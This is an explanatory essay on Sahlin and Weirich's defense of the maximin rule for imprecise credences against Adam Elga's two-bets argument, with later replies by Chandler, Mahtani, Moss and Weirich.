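# Sahlin and Weirich's "Unsharp Sharpness": a defense of imprecise credences in decisions

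## Imprecise credences and Elga's two bets

In *Unsharp Sharpness* (*Theoria*, 2014), the decision theorists Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defend a rule for making decisions with probabilities that are ranges instead of exact numbers. They were responding to the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational agent never has such probabilities, because nobody can give an acceptable account of how an agent who had them should act. His argument rests on an example with two small bets.

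### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow is 20% confident that it will rain. In the standard theory, a single probability function represents all of a rational agent's credences. It assigns every proposition a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers for a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

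To simplify the calculations, Elga assumes an agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally, so her utilities can be measured in dollars. Suppose a bet wins her $50 if it rains and loses her $4 otherwise, and her credence in rain is 0.2. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80. She would gain nothing by declining the bet, so she takes it.

Her credence here is sharp, meaning that it is one exact number. Elga opens his paper with a case in which an exact number looks out of place. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag, in this order: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-size tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no statistics on what such people carry, and no symmetry among the possibilities that would justify an even split. An answer of 54% looks as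 arbitrary as 91% or 18%. A natural reply is a range, say 10% to 80%, which is an imprecise credence (Elga's word is "unsharp"). The difficulty is that the onlooker's evidence is too unspecific to favor any particular number, so a faster computer or a better brain would not help. Scarce evidence alone would not cause this difficulty. Hardly anyone has evidence on whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence very near 50% is clearly right.

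Elga finds this line of thought plausible but rejects it. He argues only that a perfectly rational person must have exact credences. His argument does not rule out that two such people with the same evidence could have different credences about the toothpaste, such as 0.3 and 0.6.

A range for each proposition summarizes an imprecise state of belief but leaves out some information. The agent's whole state of belief is represented by a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an agent with credal set *P* has the set of values {*p*(*X*) : *p* ∈ *P*} for a proposition *X*. If the values for *H* run from 0.1 to 0.8, the values for not-*H* run from 0.2 to 0.9, but the two ranges alone do not show that any function with *H* at 0.8 has not-*H* at 0.2. Each option also has a set of expected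 utilities, one for each function. When different functions rank different options first, the standard rule no longer settles what to do.

### Miss Julie and the maximin rule

Gärdenfors and Sahlin took up that problem in 1982, in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, with the example of Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows everything relevant about the players in the first match and expects it to be so even that luck will decide it. She knows nothing about the players in the second. She has heard that in the third, one player is excellent and the other an amateur, so the better player is sure to win, but she doesn't know which one that is. If asked for the probability that a given player will win, she would say 50% for all three matches. An agent who goes only by probabilities and utilities has to treat bets on the three matches alike.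 Yet it seems reasonable for Miss Julie to bet on the match she understands and refuse the same terms on the other two.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin's decision procedure allows for this, and Weirich's *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* (2001) explains its steps clearly. The agent starts with every probability function that her information does not rule out. She ranks these functions by reliability, which depends on how much good evidence supports each one, so a function backed by careful statistical testing ranks above one based on guesswork. She then sets a threshold and drops every function below it. She chooses the threshold according to how much "epistemic risk" she will accept, meaning the risk of discarding the correct function. A higher threshold leaves fewer functions and carries more of this risk. Finally, she works out each option's expected utility under every remaining function and picks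 an option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This last step is the maximin rule, also known as MMEU (for maximizing minimum expected utility) or Γ-maximin.

Suppose each of Miss Julie's bets wins $12 if a certain player wins the match and loses $10 otherwise. For the match she understands, suppose only the probability function that gives the player a 0.5 chance meets the threshold. The expected gain is $1, so she accepts. For the match she knows nothing about, suppose the probabilities that meet the threshold range from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.2 the expected gain is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 10 = −$5.60, which is worse than the zero she gets by declining, so she declines. She would decline a bet on the opposing player for the same reason. In the lopsided match, the functions that meet the threshold put the player's chance near 0 or near 1, so the lowest expected gain is close to −$10.

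Weirich points out that the procedure joins two older rules. With full information, only one function is left, and the agent maximizes expected utility. With no information, she compares the worst outcomes of her options, which is the classical maximin rule. He also notes that the agent decides how much epistemic risk to run, but once the threshold is set, the procedure fixes how cautious she is about bad results.

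The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a much more liberal rule in a 1951 lecture, *Rational Decisions* (reprinted 1992). As Weirich states it, an option is rational if it maximizes expected utility under at least one function in the credal set, so several options may be rational when the functions disagree. Miss Julie may take the bet on the unknown players, because taking it has the highest expected utility at 0.8, and she may refuse it, because refusing has the highest expected utility at 0.2. Weirich, who later defended the maximin rule with Sahlin, preferred Good's rule at the time. He agreed that unreliable probabilities make a bet riskier, but he wanted to count that risk as part of the bet's outcome, where it lowers the utility, and he doubted that rationality always requires as much caution as the maximin rule does.

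### The two bets

Elga's example, the two-bets case, concerns some proposition *H*, for instance that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A: the agent loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B: the agent wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent decides whether to take Bet A, and immediately afterwards she decides whether to take Bet B. She knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, and she knows their terms. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Her opinion about *H* stays the same throughout, and she gets no new evidence, forgets none, and does not reinterpret what she has. She also does not think that taking a bet affects whether *H* is true.

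There are four ways the afternoon can go. Writing *p* for the probability of *H*, they come out as follows.

| Bets accepted | Gain if *H* is true | Gain if *H* is false | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25*p* |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 |

An agent with a sharp credence *p* in *H* always takes at least one bet. Bet A has a positive expected gain when *p* is below 3/5, and Bet B has one when *p* is above 2/5. Every value of *p* from 0 to 1 meets at least one condition, and values between 2/5 and 3/5 meet both. The expected gains of the two bets also sum to $5 whatever *p* is, so at least one of them must be $2.50 or more. The agent need not take both bets. If her credence in *H* is 0.9, for example, she maximizes her expected gain by refusing A and taking B.

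If the agent has an imprecise credence in *H* of 10% to 80%, her expected gain ranges from −$5 (at 80%) to $12.50 (at 10%) for Bet A, and from −$7.50 (at 10%) to $10 (at 80%) for Bet B. For each bet, some functions in her credal set favor taking it and others favor refusing it.

### Elga's argument

The main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. She can see in advance that she will get nothing if she rejects both and a certain $5 if she accepts both. The setup is the reverse of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Elga admits that he has no further argument for the premise. He asks readers to picture the agent in detail and to agree that something has gone wrong with her.

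Not everyone would accept this premise. Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers who developed the theory of credal sets, had considered a similar case and saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two separate decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, once repeated a definition of a coward that he had heard credited to General George Marshall: someone who will bet neither on an event nor against it at certain favorable odds. He commented that "cowards may be rational." Still, the premise is hard to deny for this agent, who wants only money and knows that accepting both bets guarantees $5.

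If the premise is right, it counts against permissive rules. Good's rule allows the agent to refuse Bet A, since refusing is best at a credence of 0.8, and to refuse Bet B, since refusing is best at 0.1. If she applies the rule to each bet in turn, she may refuse both. No single probability function recommends both refusals, but the rule doesn't require her to use the same function for both bets.

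The opposite approach is to adopt a strict rule. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, defines this as a rule under which the agent picks one function from her credal set and maximizes expected utility by it. (He also defines a "demanding" rule, which permits an option only if it is best under every function, and which would leave the agent with no permissible option in many ordinary situations.) Elga's example of a strict rule is the midpoint rule, which treats a credence of 10% to 80% as 45%. This handles the two bets, since at 45% each has a positive expected gain and the agent takes both.

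Elga objects that strictness gives up what made imprecise credences attractive. Suppose a ticket is worth $100 if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste and nothing otherwise. Under the midpoint rule, the onlooker should pay up to $45 for it and no more. But if the evidence is too unspecific to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. Elga also wrote that people who follow the midpoint rule bet just as if they had sharp credences. He corrected this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), after the philosopher Sarah Moss described an agent who follows the rule but bets as no rational agent with sharp credences would. Elga thinks this leaves the midpoint rule in an even worse position.

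So a defender of imprecise credences wants a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still makes Bet B optional when it is offered alone. Elga could think of three proposals that fit, and he rejects each one.

On the narrowing proposal, acting changes what the agent believes. When she refuses Bet A, she discards the credence functions on which refusing was a mistake, and her credence in *H* narrows from 10–80% to 60–80%. Bet B then has an expected gain of at least $5, so she accepts it. A strong objection is that her opinion changes without any evidence. Suppose she could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. She must become confident of rain if she chooses the poncho and of dry weather if she chooses the jacket, although she knows that her clothes don't affect the weather and that she has no special gift for sensing rain.

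Under the planning proposal, her beliefs stay the same, but when she refuses Bet A she plans to accept Bet B, and she carries out that plan unless something unforeseen happens. The sequence proposal adds a standard for series of actions, so refusing both bets may be irrational even if each refusal is rational by itself.

Elga answers both proposals with the same example. Sally cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one situation she has refused Bet A and is now offered Bet B. In the other she is only ever offered Bet B. Refusing Bet A neither cost nor won her any money, so she has the same amount in both situations. Her beliefs about rain and the possible results of taking or refusing Bet B are also the same. Because nothing she cares about differs, Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both situations. Under the planning proposal,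 however, she may refuse Bet B when it is offered alone but not after refusing Bet A. The sequence proposal also treats the situations differently. Under it, refusing Bet B is rational as a single act in both, but refusing it after Bet A would complete an irrational sequence, so she could not be perfectly rational.

This reply depends mainly on the assumption that the past matters to a rational choice only through its effect on what the agent can still get. One might object that Sally has a plan in one situation and not in the other. Elga answers that if she minds breaking the plan, she cares about something besides money, contrary to the description of the case. If she doesn't mind, he thinks a rule against breaking plans is about as well founded as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice", including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject this, arguing that people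 who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want. Elga acknowledges their position but does not try to refute it at length.

In defending Good's rule, Weirich had suggested that an agent should keep track of the bets she has already made and judge new ones by their effect on her net wealth. This is sensible advice for someone who holds earlier bets, but Sally holds none after refusing Bet A, so it doesn't help her.

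Roberts accepts that Sally's two situations call for the same verdict but offers a different answer to Elga. On his view, an imprecise credence is a vague one, meaning that the agent's credence is some exact number but it is indeterminate which. It is then indeterminate, in both situations, whether Sally should take Bet B. If she refuses both bets, one of her refusals is definitely a mistake, but there is no fact about which. Roberts concedes that, on this view, there is sometimes no determinate answer to what an agent ought to do.

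### The maximin rule in footnote 21

Elga argues against imprecise credences by elimination, so a single acceptable rule that he overlooked or put in the wrong group would defeat his argument, even if every step about plans and ponchos is sound. The maximin rule does not fit easily into his groups. It is not permissive in Good's sense, because it usually singles out one option. It also does not set a single price for the toothpaste ticket. An agent who follows it with a credence of 10% to 80% would pay at most $10 for the ticket but would want at least $80 to issue one.

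In footnote 21 of his paper, Elga describes Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory, which uses reliability ratings and a rule to choose the option with "the largest minimal expected utility". He counts it among the theories that can permit an agent to refuse both bets. In the next footnote, he adds that his argument does not undermine the theory if it is meant only for agents who are not perfectly rational.

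Elga's classification of the rule makes sense if the agent considers each bet separately. The lowest expected gain is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B, while refusing has an expected gain of zero under every function. An agent who applies the maximin rule this way therefore refuses both bets and forgoes the $5. But Elga's agent knows, when she decides about Bet A, that Bet B is coming. Sahlin and Weirich attack the claim in footnote 21, and Elga withdrew it in 2012.

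## How the maximin rule passes Elga's test

Sahlin and Weirich's four-page article (*Theoria* 80(1), 100–103) mentions three theories that Elga's argument threatens: Levi's, Gärdenfors and Sahlin's, and that of the philosopher Henry Kyburg. These theories use different decision rules. Sahlin and Weirich defend only the rule to maximize minimum expected utility, and only against Elga's objection. Their defense could therefore succeed even if every other rule for imprecise credences failed, or if the maximin rule had faults unrelated to Elga's argument.

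Elga read the argument in a manuscript dated March 2012, well before it was published. He summarizes it in errata that he last substantially updated that May.

### Reasoning back from Bet B

The agent in Elga's summary has the widest possible credence in *H*, from 0% to 100%. She knows that she follows the maximin rule, and she expects to follow it when Bet B comes even if she breaks it on Bet A. So she can predict that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B and gain $5 for certain. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too and gain nothing. The rule therefore requires her to take Bet A and then Bet B.

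The reasoning also works for a credence of 10% to 80%. Mahtani (2016) uses this range in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* to set out the reply, before arguing that such agents can't predict their own bets. The agent would refuse either bet if it were the only one offered. When she knows that both are coming, she first considers her last decision.

| Bet A | Bet B | Gain if *H* is true | Gain if *H* is false | Lowest expected gain |
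| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken | Take | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Taken | Refuse | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
| Refused | Take | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Refused | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she has taken Bet A, she will take Bet B, since $5 is better than −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B, since $0 is better than −$7.50. So when she decides about Bet A, she is choosing between $5 and $0.

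This is foresight, or backward induction. Unlike the planning proposal, it doesn't require her to stick to a plan. She takes Bet B after Bet A because her rule recommends it at that moment, and she only has to predict this beforehand.

Refusing Bet A would break the rule, so to evaluate that option she must also predict what she would do just after breaking it. This is why Elga assumes in his summary that she would go back to following the rule.

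### Why lowest values don't add up

For an agent with a sharp credence, the expected gain of two bets together is the sum of their separate expected gains. Bet B therefore adds 25*p* − 10 to her expected gain whether or not she holds Bet A. At a credence of 0.45, for example, it adds $1.25 in both cases. She can judge the bets one at a time, and looking ahead would not change her decision about either.

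Lowest expected gains don't work this way. The figures for the two bets, −$5 and −$7.50, sum to −$12.50, but taking both bets has a lowest expected gain of $5. The two low figures come from different probability functions. Bet A is at its worst when *H* has a probability of 0.8, and at that probability Bet B has an expected gain of $10. Bet B is at its worst at 0.1, where Bet A has an expected gain of $12.50. No function in the credal set makes both bets look bad. In general, writing *E*ₚ for the expected gain under a function *p*,

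min [*E*ₚ(A) + *E*ₚ(B)] ≥ min *E*ₚ(A) + min *E*ₚ(B),

where each minimum is taken over the whole credal set. The gap between the two sides can be large when the bets offset each other, as these do.

So the effect of Bet B depends on what the agent already holds. It lowers her minimum from zero to −$7.50 if she holds nothing, but if she holds Bet A, it raises her minimum from −$5 to $5, much as an insurance policy would.

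Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), criticizes Elga's argument for missing this kind of dependence. The total payoff of a choice about one bet depends on what the agent does about the other, and calculations made for each bet separately omit this. A referee worried that requiring agents to take their later decisions into account demands a lot of them. Chandler replied that decision theory already demands a lot, such as coherent probabilities, and that Elga's agent knows from the start that Bet B is coming. It is hard to see why even a very liberal theory would excuse her for ignoring it.

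### Sally's choices

Elga rejected the planning and sequence proposals because they treat Sally differently depending on whether she has refused Bet A or is only ever offered Bet B. The maximin rule passes this test. If Sally's credence in rain is 10% to 80%, her lowest expected gain in both situations is −$7.50 if she takes Bet B and zero if she refuses it, so she should refuse it in both.

The rule forbids her to refuse both bets because it forbids her to refuse Bet A when she knows that Bet B is coming. If she refuses Bet A anyway, she has already made her mistake by the time she faces Bet B. The rule then tells her to refuse again, even though this leaves her with nothing. The certain $5 is no longer available, and all she can still get is a gamble that she would have been right to refuse if she had never been offered Bet A. This diagnosis is more definite than the sequence proposal's,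 on which neither refusal is a mistake taken singly, and more definite than Roberts's view that one of the refusals is a mistake but there is no fact about which.

The rule does give different advice about Bet B when Sally has *taken* Bet A. Mahtani concludes that this doesn't revive Elga's objection, because the agent cares about minimum expected utility and the minimums differ. That explanation is a little awkward for Sally, who cares only about money, but her possible monetary outcomes also differ. After taking Bet A, she chooses between a certain $5 and a gamble that could cost her $10, whereas if she is offered Bet B alone, she chooses between a gamble and keeping what she has.

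A critic could answer that Bet B adds $15 or subtracts $10 in either case, and that someone who values every dollar equally should always value the same additions equally. Agents with sharp credences do, because for them the expected gain from two bets is the sum of the expected gains from each. But requiring this of every rational agent comes close to assuming Elga's conclusion.

People still disagree about this. In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper, written by the AI model Claude, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Like the 2010 paper, the summary lists Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule among those that let an agent refuse both bets, although the post also links to the errata. Grilo agreed with Elga's conclusion. Two commenters, Evan LaForge and Michael St Jules, objected that an agent who knows about Bet B should take it into account when she decides about Bet A. LaForge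 gave the example of a game between two teams he knows nothing about. He would turn down a bet at 2:1 odds on either team alone, but he would bet on both together because that guarantees a profit.

Grilo answered in the forum discussion with more text from Claude, labeled as such. According to one reply, backward induction favors taking Bet A only if the agent would take Bet B after taking Bet A and refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. She would then choose differently in situations that are identical in every respect she cares about, which Elga's example of Sally rules out.

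The forum objection to the maximin rule rests on a confusion between two comparisons. Elga compares a Sally who has refused Bet A with a Sally who never heard of it, and both face the same choice. In the forum objection, the comparison is between an agent who has refused Bet A and one who has taken it. All four possible results differ between these two agents, as the table shows.

The objection is stronger against St Jules, who was not defending the maximin rule. He argued that taking Bet A removes any chance of ending up with neither bet, whereas someone who refuses it might also refuse Bet B. On his approach the agent may accept or refuse Bet B, so she can't predict her choice from her own principles, as she could under the maximin rule.

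### Exact prices

Elga also wanted a rule that leaves Bet B optional when it is offered alone, but the maximin rule tells the agent to refuse it. Grilo raised a similar worry in the forum discussion, suggesting that imprecise probabilities are supposed to make Bet A optional. One might therefore suspect that the maximin rule passes the two-bets case only by being as strict as the midpoint rule.

Elga objected to the midpoint rule because it sets one exact price for the toothpaste ticket. The maximin agent buys a ticket only at $10 or less and issues one only at $80 or more, and at prices in between she does neither. This gap reflects how little she knows, and it would shrink with better evidence. It is still fair to ask why her evidence should fix the limits at exactly $10 and $80, but that question arises for anyone who represents a credence by a range with exact ends, whatever rule they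 follow. Elga had also allowed in 2010 that the range might have vague boundaries.

### What the agent must know about herself

The reply depends on the agent's predictions about her own behavior. Chandler states precisely what the agent needs to know and proves that the maximin rule then passes Elga's test for any range.

Sahlin and Weirich begin with Elga's premise that a rational agent takes at least one of the bets. This premise does not follow from the principle of dominance, on which an agent should never choose an option that is worse than another available option however things turn out. Taking neither bet is worse than taking both however things turn out, but the agent never chooses between those two options. She chooses whether to take Bet A, and later whether to take Bet B. The premise therefore needs other support, and Elga offers only an appeal to intuition.

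Chandler proposes a slightly weaker principle. In addition to knowing about both bets and keeping the same opinion of *H*, the agent must meet these conditions:

- She is certain that she will choose rationally when Bet B comes.
- She knows what her own credences are.
- She is certain that her opinion of *H* will stay the same.
- When Bet B comes, she remembers what she did about Bet A, and she is certain beforehand that she will.

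Elga already describes her as sure that her opinion won't change. The conditions about her future rationality and her knowledge of her own credences are more substantial, since an agent could be perfectly rational without being certain of it.

For the proof, let the agent's credence in *H* run from *a* to *b*. Suppose first that *a* is greater than 2/5. The lowest expected gain from Bet B is then 25*a* − 10, which is above zero, so she will take Bet B if she refuses Bet A, and she can't end up with neither bet.

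Now suppose that *a* is 2/5 or less. If she refuses Bet A, her expected gain under the function that gives *H* the probability *a* is at most zero, whatever she does about Bet B, so her lowest expected gain is also at most zero. If she takes Bet A, she can add Bet B and be certain of $5. She will refuse Bet B only if the lowest expected gain from Bet A by itself, 15 − 25*b*, is at least $5. Taking Bet A therefore has a lowest expected gain of at least $5, so she takes it.

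The proof has to allow for her refusing Bet B, because she may do so when her range is narrow. Suppose her credence in *H* runs from 0.1 to 0.3. If she has taken Bet A, that bet alone has a lowest expected gain of 15 − 25 × 0.3, or $7.50. This is better than the $5 from both bets, so she refuses Bet B. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, so she refuses it too. She therefore compares $7.50 with zero and takes Bet A alone. With a credence of 0.7 to 0.9, she would take only Bet B, for the corresponding reason. In general, she takes Bet A alone when her whole range lies below 2/5, Bet B alone when it all lies above 3/5, and both bets when any part of it lies between those values.

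The argument depends on how sure she is of her later choice, though she can be less sure than Chandler assumes. Take the 10–80% agent again, and suppose she thinks there is a chance *q*, unrelated to *H*, that she will wrongly refuse Bet B after taking Bet A. The lowest expected gain from taking Bet A is then 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 5 − 10*q*. If she is sure that she would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A, she should take Bet A as long as *q* is below one half. If *q* is 0.6, the lowest expected gain is −$1, and under the maximin rule she should refuse Bet A. She then refuses Bet B as well and gives up the $5 without breaking her rule.

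An agent with a sharp credence doesn't need this confidence in herself. If her credence in *H* is 2/5 or less, taking Bet A has an expected gain of at least $5 whatever she does afterwards, while refusing it has an expected gain of at most zero. If her credence is higher, she will take Bet B even if she refused Bet A. Chandler includes a proof that sharp credences satisfy Elga's original, stronger principle. The two kinds of agent therefore differ, but Elga would need to explain why rationality should require good results even from agents who expect to choose badly later. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) likewise argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

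### Elga's concession

Elga accepted the reply in his errata, where he calls the claim in footnote 21 incorrect and concludes that the maximin rule "escapes the criticisms" in his paper. He adds that he should have seen this long before, because Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points in a long email correspondence, and he apologizes to Seidenfeld. He credits Sahlin and Weirich with explaining the error independently.

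That correspondence appears in a footnote to the 2010 paper, where Elga thanks Seidenfeld and observes that he and his colleagues distinguish sharply between problems in which an agent decides step by step and versions in which she doesn't. Elga adds that their theory lets an agent adopt a "security rule", and that some security rules would require her to take at least one of the bets. He did not apply this point to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule two footnotes later. On the maximin rule, the errata correct only his remark about Gärdenfors and Sahlin, but the same correction should cover the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Their 1989 theory also uses the maximin rule, and Elga had listed it among those that permit refusing both bets.

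Elga kept his conclusion that rational credences are sharp, but pointed out that the maximin rule violates some classical axioms of decision theory and sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. He had argued by eliminating every rule he could think of, so his case now depends on whether such problems are serious enough to eliminate maximin too.

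## Whether the reply covers other rules and reasoning about AI risk

The maximin agent can work out in advance what she will do about Bet B because her rule settles it, and the same is true of some other rules. Under the maximax rule, an agent chooses the option whose *highest* expected utility is greatest. Suppose her credence in *H* is 10% to 80%. If she has refused Bet A, she takes Bet B, whose expected gain could be as high as $10. If she has taken Bet A, she refuses Bet B, because Bet A alone could be worth $12.50 and the pair is worth only $5. When deciding on Bet A, she therefore compares $12.50 with $10 and takes Bet A alone. Mahtani notes that similar reasoning works for Hurwicz's criterion, under which the agent weighs an option's highest and lowest expected utilities according to how optimistic she is.

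Chandler left open whether maximax passes Elga's test for every range, but it does. If some function in the credal set gives *H* a probability above 2/5, Bet B has a positive expected gain under that function, so a maximax agent who has refused Bet A will take Bet B. Otherwise, every function gives Bet A an expected gain of at least $5, so she takes Bet A.

### Why permissive rules fail the test

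Chandler proves that Good's permissive rule fails, even for an agent who knows that she will choose rationally and that her opinion won't change. His example is a credal set with two members, one giving *H* a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If the agent has refused Bet A, the first function favors refusing Bet B (zero is better than −$10) and the second favors taking it. If she has taken Bet A, the two functions again favor different choices. The rule permits either choice in both cases, so she can't use it to predict what she will do.

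Suppose she thinks she is as likely to take Bet B as to refuse it, whatever she does about Bet A. Under the function that is certain of *H*, taking Bet A has an expected gain of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10, or −$2.50, and refusing it has one of 0.5 × 15, or $7.50. She may therefore refuse Bet A. When Bet B comes, she may refuse that as well, because the other function treats it as a sure loss. (Chandler's printed calculation uses the function that is certain *H* is false. Under that function taking Bet A is better, by $10 to −$5, but the proof goes through with the other one.)

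The extreme probabilities aren't essential. For the 10–80% agent with the same even chances, at a probability of 0.8, refusing Bet A has an expected gain of $5 and taking it has an expected gain of zero. Refusing Bet B is then best at a probability of 0.1.

The result also holds under the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative is better under every function in the credal set. With only two options, as at each step of Elga's case, maximality and Good's rule permit the same choices.

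An agent who knew her own habits might still avoid refusing both bets. If she were sure that she always takes a bet that completes a guaranteed gain and never takes one on its own, she would expect $5 from taking Bet A and nothing from refusing it, so even Good's rule would require her to take it. But this depends on her habits, and someone with different habits could follow the same rule and refuse both bets.

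### Mahtani's objection

Mahtani accepts the maximin calculation but doubts that people with imprecise credences can make the prediction it starts from. She considers bets that return $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. She would gladly pay 1 cent for such a bet and would never pay 99. At 45 cents she wavers, and if she has to decide, she might toss a coin or go with her mood. She could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani calls such betting unstable. For a fair coin toss, betting is unstable only at a price of exactly 50 cents, but for someone with a credence of 10% to 80% it is unstable at every price from 10 to 80 cents.

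Unstable choices are hard to predict. Mahtani compares them to guessing, after a brief look and with a prize at stake, whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. An onlooker who knew all the guesser's evidence and how much she wanted the prize still couldn't predict her answer, and neither could the guesser herself.

Bet B looks like a choice of this kind. An agent who has refused Bet A has to decide whether to put up $10 for a return of $25 if *H* is true. This is equivalent to paying 40 cents for a $1 ticket, a price well inside her range. So when she decides about Bet A, she can't tell what she will do about Bet B and therefore can't reason backward from that choice.

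Mahtani uses this to make Elga's challenge harder. The defender now needs a rule that makes it irrational to refuse both bets and still allows for the unstable betting that typically goes with imprecise credences.

| Rule or proposal | Leaves room for unstable betting | Rules out refusing both bets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive rules | Yes | No |
| Midpoint rule | No | Yes |
| Maximin with foresight | No | Yes |
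| Narrowing | Not over time | Yes |
| Planning and sequence | Yes, outside special cases | Yes |

The entry for narrowing depends on another example. Someone agrees to pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on rain. The betting slips blow away, the bookmaker cancels the bet, and five minutes later she is unwilling to pay even 50 cents for the same ticket. Mahtani thinks a rational person could do this, but under the narrowing proposal the bettor's credence would have risen to at least 51% when she made the first bet.

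The planning and sequence proposals do best, because a defender can limit them to choices that belong together, such as the two bets, and let people waver elsewhere. Elga's objection about Sally still applies to them, and Mahtani doesn't try to answer it.

Mahtani also objects to Elga's own position. If sharp credences are compatible with unstable betting, then having them doesn't explain why a rational agent would never refuse both bets. If they require stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational, since nearly everyone wavers over some range of prices. She argues that Elga can't answer this by saying that people merely fall short of an ideal. Refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense, and whatever explains this has to apply to ordinary sensible people, so Elga's view would imply that they are foolish too.

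### Agents who know that they follow the rule

A defender of the maximin rule can answer that the reply was about ideal agents. Elga's conclusion covers every perfectly rational agent, so a single possible agent who has imprecise credences, follows the rule and knows that she follows it would be a counterexample. Ordinary people's wavering doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. Mahtani herself says that unstable betting is typical of imprecise credences but not necessary. She imagines someone with an arbitrary policy of accepting every bet that her evidence and preferences leave undecided. That person bets stably although her credences are imprecise, and the same could be true of someone who sticks to maximin.

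Mahtani asks what reason there would be to think that someone lacked a sharp credence if her betting were perfectly stable. The maximin agent provides a reason because she reliably refuses both to buy and to sell the $1 ticket at prices inside her range, whereas an agent with a sharp credence who cares only about money would be willing to do one or the other at every price. Her refusals reveal an imprecise credence even though her betting is stable.

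She also doesn't have to be certain of her later choice. She can tolerate even more doubt about taking Bet B after Bet A if she is just as unsure what she would do after refusing Bet A. Suppose her later decision is a coin toss to her either way. If she takes Bet A, her lowest expected gain is zero, the average of $5 and −$5 at a probability of 0.8. If she refuses it, her lowest expected gain is half of −$7.50, or −$3.75. So she takes Bet A and passes Elga's test whatever she does next.

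But if she gives herself only a 20% chance of taking Bet B, the two figures are −$3 and −$1.50, and she refuses Bet A.

These answers defend the reply as a response to Elga, but they don't explain why ordinary people would take the $5. Most people have never heard of maximin and don't reason backward from predictions about themselves. They probably just notice that the two bets together guarantee a profit and decide on them as a pair. That is closer to the planning proposal than to anything in Sahlin and Weirich's argument.

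### Other ways to defend permissive rules

Someone who prefers a permissive rule can also question Elga's premise that a rational agent never refuses both bets, as Sarah Moss does in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015). Mahtani reports that Moss describes cases with the same structure in which refusing both bets doesn't seem irrational, because the agent changes her mind between the two. In such cases a good deal of time has usually passed, and the agent shows signs of having struggled with the question.

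Mahtani accepts Moss's point but thinks that Elga's case survives it. Elga's bets come one right after the other, and they can be about a question that nobody would agonize over. An agent who refuses both within a minute, with no sign of second thoughts, still looks irrational. Moss's point therefore reduces how often permissive rules give a bad result, but Elga's example remains one of the bad cases. Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, argues that Moss's own decision rule, like those of Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, has difficulty making sense of ambiguity aversion over time. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for bets with known probabilities that Miss Julie shows, and it is one of the reasons people wanted imprecise credences.

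Bradley and Steele also raise the point about foresight, but their main objection is to the standard that Elga applies. One principle they reject requires that an agent's whole series of decisions never turn out worse than another series she could have chosen. They think this is no use to someone deciding what to do now, who can only make the best decision available at the time.

When a permissive agent refuses Bet A, she doesn't know that she will refuse Bet B too, so the natural response that the loss in Elga's case is easy to foresee is less clearly true of her. She never knowingly picks the worse of two available options, but under Elga's premise, this is not enough for perfect rationality.

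### Weirich's own rule

Weirich still favors a permissive rule like Good's. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich (2021) defends a version that also covers imprecise utilities. The agent has a set of pairs, each with a probability assignment and a utility assignment, and she may choose any act that maximizes expected utility under at least one pair. He argues that no consideration supports a stricter requirement, provided that the outcomes of an option include the risk of choosing it. So he doesn't think rationality requires the maximin rule, and the 2014 article shows only that Elga's argument fails to exclude that rule.

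The book assumes ideal agents, who Weirich says know their own minds, including their beliefs, desires and cognitive powers. A maximin agent needs this self-knowledge to look ahead. It isn't enough for an agent under a permissive rule, because she can know everything about her present attitudes and still not know which of two permitted acts she will choose.

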